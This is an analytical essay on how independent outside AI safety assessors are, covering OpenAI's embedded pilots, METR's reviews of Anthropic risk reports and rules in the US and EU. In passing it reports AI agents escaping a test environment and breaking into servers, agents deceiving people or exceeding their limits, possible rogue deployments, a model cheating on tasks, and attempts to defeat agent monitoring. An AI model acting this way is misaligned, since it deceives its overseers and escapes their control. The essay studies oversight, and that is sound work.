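### The access OpenAI promised and the access it gave

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts that in September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies promised outside evaluators access like that of their own employees. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model comes too late, because the model could already have caused harm while the company used it internally.

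OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors in November: Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing some of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI decides whether they can see more, and Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access. Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI provides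 computing power and equipment and must approve each member of the team.

Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI sees the report before publication and may ask Transluce to remove non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that one of these models deceived its users, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but not the public. That committee is part of the client, as a company's audit committee is.

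Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027. This gives Transluce a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI while it writes the first report, much like an auditor hoping to keep a client. But Transluce has promised to publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers will see some of the limits.

Apollo has similar freedom to describe the limits on its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December Apollo had already said OpenAI had narrowed the work, which might prevent a firm conclusion about whether the models could act against users.

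Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily. But he thought the pilot fell short of Altman's pledge and looked like a retreat from it. The planned follow-up with Transluce should show whether he is right.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that a safety argument is weak, because publishing that finding doesn't help attackers.

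### What developers want from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describes three uses for outside assessment in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). An assessor can confirm the developer's work by repeating tests, checking whether they measure the right thing or judging whether the evidence supports the conclusion. An assessor can also test the model with methods of its own. Or it can supply expertise or extra staff that the developer lacks, for example in biology.

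Outsiders who work as extra staff on the developer's own tests are useful, but they don't provide assurance to anyone but the developer. The phrase "outside experts tested the model" in a press release could describe any of these jobs, so readers need to know which one the experts did.

Repeating tests comes closest to the back-checks in Gujarat. The forum suggests focusing on results that are surprising or close to a danger threshold, where a small error could change the decision. The assessor needs almost the same version of the model and full records of the original test, which developers may find difficult to provide. AI models can also give different answers to the same question, so two honest testers won't always get the same result.

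The forum says that reviews of test methods are most valuable early, while the developer can still improve the tests. Early review probably does improve them, but an assessor that helped design the tests may later have to judge its own advice. American rules restrict the non-audit services that auditors can provide to audit clients partly for this reason. The forum also recommends repeated discussion between reviewers and developers, which can correct mistakes but also gives the developer a chance to talk reviewers out of their criticisms.

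Under the forum's approach, developers decide when to bring in outside assessors and how deeply those assessors look. The forum says that outside work complements internal safety processes and does not replace them. This is reasonable advice for a company seeking a second view, but it is a weaker basis for public trust because a company can order a thorough review of its strongest claim and no review of its weakest.

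### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers could tell a light review from a demanding one. At each higher level, the assessor must take less on trust and examine more of the company.

| Level | Basis of the assessment | What the assessor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, mostly about a particular system | Whether claims about that system hold up if the information is honest | The best existing practice, and the recommended baseline |
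| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company | Whether the company's wider practices also support its claims | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Even less reliance on the company's word, across its systems, processes and risks | Much the same with greater confidence, but serious deception is still possible | Not yet feasible |
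| AAL-4 | Strong enough to withstand an attempt to mislead the assessor | That the company has not deceived the assessor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

A level describes how much an assessor could find out, not how safe the developer is. An AAL-2 audit could conclude that a developer's safeguards are poor, while an AAL-1 audit could approve a model based on false information. The levels also don't measure independence directly. An assessor with excellent access could still soften its conclusions to protect its relationship with the developer.

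Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. The November pilots go further in some ways, because assessors work on site and read models' raw reasoning. But Transluce is examining only one group of tests and depends on OpenAI for any wider access, so its pilot probably doesn't provide the company-wide view that AAL-2 requires.

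Employees of METR, Apollo and Transluce are among the paper's many contributors. They know the practical obstacles better than most people, but their employers would benefit if developers had to buy or permit more auditing. According to the paper, current evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes funding.

### Ties other than fees

METR uses the free model access it gets from developers for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Evaluations can't happen without access, so providing it for them is like letting an auditor into the warehouse. Free access for other work is closer to a gift, because METR would otherwise have to pay for it. METR discloses the arrangement but not its monetary value, so readers can't tell how much METR would lose if a developer ended it.

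An assessor and a developer can also share a source of money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is Jaan Tallinn, has recommended grants to METR. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, so his wealth depends partly on Anthropic's success. METR's ban on donations from AI company employees doesn't cover investors. There is no sign that Tallinn has influenced METR's findings, and he has long warned about the dangers of AI. But an auditor funded by a major shareholder of its client would have trouble passing the SEC's test of independence in appearance.

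Many AI company employees hold shares in their employer and plan to donate some of the proceeds. AI safety groups are natural recipients, so the nonprofits that assess developers could come to depend on the developers' success even if they never charge a fee. METR's rule prevents the most direct form of this dependence, but it may not cover donors who have left the company.

Staff move between AI developers and evaluators in both directions because few people have the necessary skills. METR's founder, who posts as elizabethbarnes and once worked at OpenAI, says METR has to compete with AI companies for researchers. An evaluator who might later apply for a job at a developer has a personal reason not to offend it. But former employees can also be unusually critical. Apollo's first mission director, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly.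 OpenAI's rules for the November pilots cover cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts.

Continued access may matter more than any of these ties. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relationships with companies had affected the design of the exercise, including an option for companies to withdraw without publicity. This is valuable evidence because METR had no fee to protect. An assessor funded by donations still needs developers to grant it access.

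### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A dispute over a mathematics test showed how a funder can affect what readers know, even if nobody alters a score. In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of unpublished problems that could take specialists hours or days. Epoch AI is a research group that says it provides trustworthy data without promoting a policy agenda. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%.

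Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had funded the test. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know this.

Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said its contract had barred it from revealing OpenAI's role until around the time of o3's launch. He called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch later said that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 of them.

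If a model does much better on the other 250 problems than on those 50, it may have learned the answers in advance. But with only 50 problems, a model that solves about a quarter of them could easily show a gap of up to roughly 13 percentage points by chance.

Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10%. The public model differed from the one announced in December, and OpenAI may have given its model more computing power or used a different set of problems, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. The more certain harm was that readers could not take the funding into account when Epoch first presented the test, because Epoch's contract ruled out even disclosure, the mildest safeguard.

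### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI decided which dates counted as part of the incident. The investigators published their report in late August.

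About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. By 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had relayed reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026, Associated Press) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information was involved.

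Korbak said OpenAI told him he was being dismissed because of how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said the company had given him no further details. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said that Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

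The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can have permission to speak to an assessor and still share something against company rules. A developer has good reasons for such rules. METR (2026) itself shares details of unreleased models only with the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codenames. In August it disclosed two security incidents, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

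The dismissals matter to assessors whatever the reason for them, because assessors can seldom tell from documents alone what a company left out. An assessor can't request a test result without knowing it exists. Employees can mention an abandoned experiment, or explain that a safeguard in the report rarely works in practice. In the Boardwalk case, a lawyer's private doubts became known because a court could demand his emails and notes. An AI assessor has no such power and depends on people being willing to talk.

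Suppose ten employees know about a serious flaw, and each has an independent 20% chance of mentioning it to an assessor. The assessor then has an 89% chance of hearing about it. If fear of dismissal cuts each employee's chance to 5%, the assessor's chance falls to 40%. Uncertainty about the rules may be enough to cause this, even if nobody forbids the conversation. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's handling of their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

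METR kept working with OpenAI. It spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring of AI agents, found several new weaknesses, and published the results on 22 October. In November it joined the embedded pilot. OpenAI's rules for that pilot cover discussions with employees. To reassure employees, such rules would need to specify clearly what they may tell an assessor and protect those who stay within the limits from punishment.

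## What have outside reviewers found in AI developers' own risk reports?

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of risk reports that Anthropic had written about its own models. METR repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low, but also found that parts of the company's argument did not support that conclusion.

### The pilot of October 2025

In its first risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was low, but thought some of the reasoning was overconfident. It doubted that Anthropic's tests would reveal a model whose written reasoning looked harmless while it pursued other aims,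 though it considered such a model unlikely in practice, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

Anthropic had little to lose from criticism at this stage. It called the review a pilot of a possible accountability process (Anthropic, 2025), and no decision under its safety policy depended on the report.

METR got most of its facts from Anthropic, so it used what it calls an assurance checklist. It listed ten assumptions behind its analysis and asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one, with a short explanation. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. Another was that Anthropic had shared everything its researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model could be. A checklist makes it harder to mislead a reviewer by omission, because a company with something to hide has to put a false answer in writing.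 METR also asked Anthropic to show the answers to its own employees, who might spot mistakes, but METR could not publish the answers.

Anthropic changed one of its answers during the review. Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but training that rewards innocent-looking reasoning can make those signs disappear. Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. This looks like an honest error, but it affected one of Anthropic's three main claims, that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks.

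METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched the company's. If one answer had been false and a quarter of the relevant staff had known, one interview would have had at best a 25% chance of exposing it, and ten would have had at best a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰).

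### Better reports or softer reviews?

Anthropic read METR's review before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement. METR says the informal understanding was that Anthropic would check it for confidential information but would not have approval over its conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes. But an earlier version listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new.

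METR may have softened its criticism because Anthropic fixed its report. METR says the published report addressed many of its objections, and a reviewer should drop an objection once the author has met it. The two months METR spent in discussion with the people it was criticising may also have softened its review. Negotiating a draft in this way could make the review more favourable even if every change was justified.

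Readers can't settle this for 2025 because they never saw the earlier draft. METR did better in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. It published one review of the report it first received and another of the revised version, and it recommends the first to readers (METR, 2026).

The second, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), lists the objections METR dropped, including two significant ones. One was that Anthropic's main argument mostly covered bad aims arising from one stage of training, although other stages might produce them too. The other was that Anthropic should say more precisely which abilities sabotage would require, so that someone could test the claim. Anthropic could meet both objections by rewriting, and METR reached the same overall conclusion in both reviews. This supports the favourable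 explanation, at least for 2026, although improving the argument does not make the model safer.

Reviewers dropped or softened other objections for reasons that readers can't check. METR was significantly concerned that training tasks might encourage models to seek power, but downgraded the concern after Anthropic privately described further checks. An automated search had failed on 4% of the tasks, and staff had done a basic review of those. METR marked where private information had changed its mind, but readers have to trust its judgment that the information was good enough.

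METR agreed in March that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It mainly doubted Anthropic's tests of the model's aims, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. During the review, Anthropic told METR that one set of experiments was flawed and had probably overstated the model's ability to misbehave unnoticed. This left METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undiscovered errors.

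Anthropic had the right to veto the March review, but it let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

### A right conclusion with inadequate support

METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed what Anthropic's February report said about models automating research. Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its tests for this ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

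The survey's lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the risk was very low.

At first, three employees said such a replacement was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) says Anthropic wrongly counted this missing response as a no, and METR expected the company to correct the error.

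Anthropic followed up selectively with employees whose answers implied more risk. This could have biased the result even if nobody felt pressure to change their answer, because some employees who gave reassuring answers may also have misunderstood the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but it did not see the conversations.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without anyone credibly reporting that the model had automated an important field of research.

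Anthropic's inadequate evidence matters even if its conclusion was right. Months of uneventful public use can't support a decision made before release, and they offer little reassurance about a model that a company uses only internally. A survey that would have produced the same reassuring result for a more dangerous model also can't detect one. By the time METR published, Anthropic already had a model that might have been more dangerous. Claude Mythos Preview was more capable than Opus 4.6, and neither the February argument nor METR's review applied to it.

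### Four developers in one exercise

When METR reviews a developer's report, the developer has already chosen the argument. For its Frontier Risk Report, also published in May 2026, METR assessed the risks itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. The assessment covered the month ending 16 March. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which non-public facts it could release, it wrote a public report covering all four.

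The companies had no right to approve the public report, though they saw a draft a week before publication and METR made minor edits in response. They could withhold or anonymise any non-public fact about themselves. METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing fact highly relevant to its conclusions, so some supporting details were left out without a note. METR also omitted some unflattering claims that it could not fully defend and that had little bearing on the main question.

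A company could withdraw quietly until it approved the release of its information. Companies that expected an embarrassing result had the most reason to withdraw, and readers can't tell whether any did.

METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

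METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied.

None of the four companies would have chosen to publicize these findings, which suggests that METR kept control of them. But METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so no single company had to answer for the findings. Investors would similarly learn little from a financial audit of four companies that did not identify which ones had weak controls.

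### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covered misalignment, automated research, and biological and chemical weapons. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an outside review when the report came out, but METR reviewed two of the three subjects. Its reviews appeared about ten and twelve weeks after the report. By then METR had already evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

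Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work for METR "relatively lightweight" because they had only the internal version of the report to review. METR had far more material for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was part of a larger assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low, but they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

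That disagreement could matter in practice, since Anthropic's duty to obtain outside review depends partly on whether a model has crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic sets these thresholds and had rewritten two of them since February. Zvi expects developers to change a threshold, or find a way around it, when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

METR's larger assessment also showed that giving reviewers more access does not always give the public more evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that, to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. Readers therefore know how much they are relying on METR's judgement, but they can't check that judgement against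 the redacted evidence.

| METR's review | Material from Anthropic | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Full report, an internal review, checklist answers, one interview | Review before publication | Nothing |
| March 2026 | Full report, an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Veto and redaction | Details in one minor point |
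| May 2026 | Survey questions, some monitoring results, an internal review | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| October 2026 | Internal version of the report | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| November 2026, with the larger assessment | Private version of the report and extensive other data | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The most serious known error in the February report was in a part METR had not reviewed. The Next Web reports that for eleven months Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic found no clear misuse, but in August it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". An outside reviewer might well have missed the problem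 too, because the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the records that would have revealed it.

Claude had an obvious conflict of interest in reviewing the August report's misalignment section, but its review was more critical than that might suggest. Claude called the section candid overall, but said one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident from which readers would have learned a good deal about the model's behaviour. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not rewrite the section to address them.

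Preparing for an outside review can uncover mistakes. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 records, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In August, before METR had examined anything, staff gathering records for it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

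### Narrower reviews at OpenAI

OpenAI has given METR more limited tasks. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI tested whether someone could retrain it to be dangerous. METR (2025) reviewed the methods of those tests but not the decision to release the model. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine.

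METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of METR's six most urgent recommendations. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for deciding when a model's abilities are dangerous enough to be rated "High" under OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance but did not share them, so METR could examine how OpenAI measured the danger but not how much danger it would have accepted. METR's discussion of OpenAI's response to this recommendation originally included a comparison with a confidential draft, but OpenAI had METR remove the comparison.

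In June 2026 OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR (2026) says the staff's review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR measures how long a task, in hours of skilled human work, a model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, and its result was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if METR counted it as success. METR published both figures and considered neither reliable. A less careful assessor could have published only the figure that suited the client.

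These were reviews of test methods and of a model, so they are not directly comparable to METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports. Google and Meta took part in the Frontier Risk Report, but METR's published list of model evaluations includes none done in partnership with either company. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 12 evaluations done in partnership with developers, all on OpenAI or Anthropic models.

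### What a few voluntary reviews can show

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall view of the risk in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026. Four agreements are little evidence of how often such reports are right. Even if a careful reviewer would reject the conclusion of 40% of them, that reviewer would still agree with four in a row 13% of the time (0.6 to the fourth power). METR's four reviews are weaker evidence than four independent reviews would be, because one organisation wrote them all and they covered related models from one company.

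The sample probably also makes the industry look better than it is, because a developer with a weak report has less reason to invite a reviewer. Anthropic invited one although its policy did not always require it. If a company this willing to accept criticism miscounted a survey answer and overlooked a set of records, developers that invite no review may well have made similar mistakes that nobody has found.

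The reviews did more to correct facts than to change conclusions. METR's questions led Anthropic to revise its account of how it had trained a model, and METR caught the miscounted survey answer. A reader can recognise these benefits without knowing the true risk of a catastrophe. It is harder to tell whether METR was right to keep agreeing with the conclusions, or whether its need for access made it reluctant to disagree. A second reviewer chosen by someone else would allow the comparison suggested earlier, but none of these reports had one.

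## What do current laws and pacts require of an AI auditor's independence?

No law required METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports. Six companies have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Rules in California, New York and the European Union also address outside assessment. Most of these rules let the developer choose the assessor and do little to define what makes an assessor independent.

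### The White House accord

President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document with four layers of control. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outsider checks the monitoring again, and an independent board committee receives all their reports.

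Under the third layer, each company should "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The outsider should assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The company decides how they are intended to operate, so an auditor could truthfully approve weak controls that work as designed. PwC had a similar task at Facebook, although the FTC's order also called for it to judge whether the controls were appropriate.

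The board committee resembles a listed company's audit committee, except that an audit committee hires the auditor. Under the accord, the company finds the auditor, and the committee oversees the work and receives the reports. The accord doesn't require the company to give the public a copy.

The accord set no dates, but the administration's AI task force agreed on some with the companies on 3 December, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

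| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The companies therefore have four weeks to hire an auditor, who may start a month before any minimum audit standards exist. The auditor has no deadline for finishing.

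The auditor's task has become less clear since September. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Monitoring a model's safety is a much bigger job than checking whether controls work as intended. The quoted promise also omits the word "independent" and the option of using an evaluator. The wording may just be loose drafting, since the accord itself hasn't changed, but a company could cite whichever version suited it.

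The word "hire" also fits some assessors better than others. A developer could hire an accounting firm or a commercial evaluator, but it could not hire METR in the ordinary sense, because METR takes no money from AI companies. METR might still count as a partner under the accord. If companies read the December promise literally, it could favour assessors who depend on fees from developers.

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance and could win work under the accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She gives the example of a firm reviewing controls it helped to design. The accord's description of the auditor doesn't rule this out, though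 American law has barred auditors from designing a listed client's financial systems since 2002.

Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on the quality of assessors' work. These are sensible proposals, and her interest doesn't make her wrong about the gaps. But under all four, the developer would still choose and pay the assessor, which is how firms like hers already do business. Qualification rules that favoured established firms' credentials could also keep out nonprofit evaluators. The quality checks would need to come from outside the industry to be of much use, given how poorly peer review worked for Arthur Andersen.

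Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. They have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Experts from competing developers may well write better standards than officials could, but the companies will then have both written the standards and chosen the auditors who assess them.

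The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and nobody can enforce it in court on the basis of its text. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Public promises still have some force, because breaking one in front of the president and five competitors would be embarrassing. The risk of embarrassment should be enough to make companies hire auditors, but it is less likely to affect how strict those auditors are, because outsiders can't easily see that.

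Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, also chaired the SEC when it revised its auditor independence rule in 2020, so the task force is familiar with a working definition of independence. The accord says its measures may eventually belong in law. If Congress enacted them, it would have to define who counts as independent, either in the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, or in another bill.

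International promises are even vaguer. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The Next Web reported in November that governments and companies that signed up in Paris had promised outside testing "where appropriate", with no deadlines.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks and the measures against them. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also report how far third-party evaluators were involved.

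A developer could comply with SB 53 by saying that it had used outside reviewers very little. The law doesn't specify who should choose or pay them, or what would make them independent. It does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer would therefore take a legal risk by inventing an outside review, but not by hiring a lenient reviewer and describing the arrangement accurately.

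An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A draft of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but legislators removed that clause before passing the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Its first version also included an annual audit, but the law as enacted follows California's approach of making developers disclose what they do.

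Disclosure at least lets outsiders compare assessments. If one developer reports that evaluators spent months with a model and another reports a week, customers and journalists can ask why. But evidence from fairness opinions and laboratory experiments suggests that disclosure alone does little to make assessors stricter.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the act in some other way.

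Companies that sign the code agree to have independent external evaluators test such models, in addition to running their own tests. A company is exempt if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already gone through the process. It is also exempt if it searches early for a qualified evaluator, for example through an open call lasting 20 business days, and can't find one. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

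The second exception is understandable, because qualified evaluators are scarce, but it lets the company judge whether applicants are qualified. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could offer unattractive terms and then report that nobody qualified had applied. The code makes this somewhat harder by requiring the company to justify the absence of an evaluator to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

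The code covers evaluators' competence in much more detail than their independence. Evaluators need expertise in the subject, experience of testing models, adequate security, and an agreement to protect confidential information. The code doesn't limit how much of an evaluator's income can come from the developer, or stop the evaluator from selling the developer other services. The developer must explain its choice of evaluator to the AI Office, which is more than the accord requires, and pass on the evaluator's report as far as confidentiality allows. The public may see only a summary.

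Another European law, the Digital Services Act of 2022, defines auditor independence in a few lines. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell it any in the 12 months after. A firm can audit the same company for at most ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. The company must publish the audit report, but can remove confidential material.

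Platforms still choose their auditors under this law. Even so, several auditors gave negative opinions in the first reports, published in late 2024. That is encouraging, but nobody repeated the audits independently, so the opinions don't show whether the auditors were strict enough.

The AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's information is insufficient or the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses. This comes closest to the Gujarat experiment, because a public authority picks the assessor and the developer can't decline. But the Commission doesn't have to use this power on any model.

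| | Who selects the assessor | Who pays | Test of independence | Who sees the report | Who checks the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | Not stated, though "hire" implies the company | The word "independent", undefined | A committee of the company's board | Nobody outside the company |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, if it uses one | Not stated | None | The public learns how far outsiders were involved | Nobody |
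| EU code of practice | The developer | Not stated | "Independent", with detailed conditions only on competence, security and confidentiality | The AI Office, subject to confidentiality | The AI Office can question the choice |
| EU AI Act, evaluations by the Commission | The Commission | The Commission | Experts must be independent of AI providers | The Commission | The Commission |
| EU Digital Services Act | The platform | The platform | Limits on other services, length of service and contingent fees | The Commission, and the public in redacted form | No dedicated inspector |

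### Licensing the certifiers

Supporters of independent verification organisations (IVOs) want governments to license private bodies that certify AI developers. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a version of this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). In their scheme, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of harm. Private regulators compete to find the best ways of achieving those outcomes, and each developer must buy one regulator's services. The government then supervises a few regulators instead of writing detailed rules for every developer.

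The main argument for this is that governments are slow and short of experts. A law that specified tests would soon be out of date, whereas a private body could change its tests in weeks and pay salaries that attract people who might otherwise work for developers. Competition also gives these bodies a reason to find cheaper and less intrusive methods.

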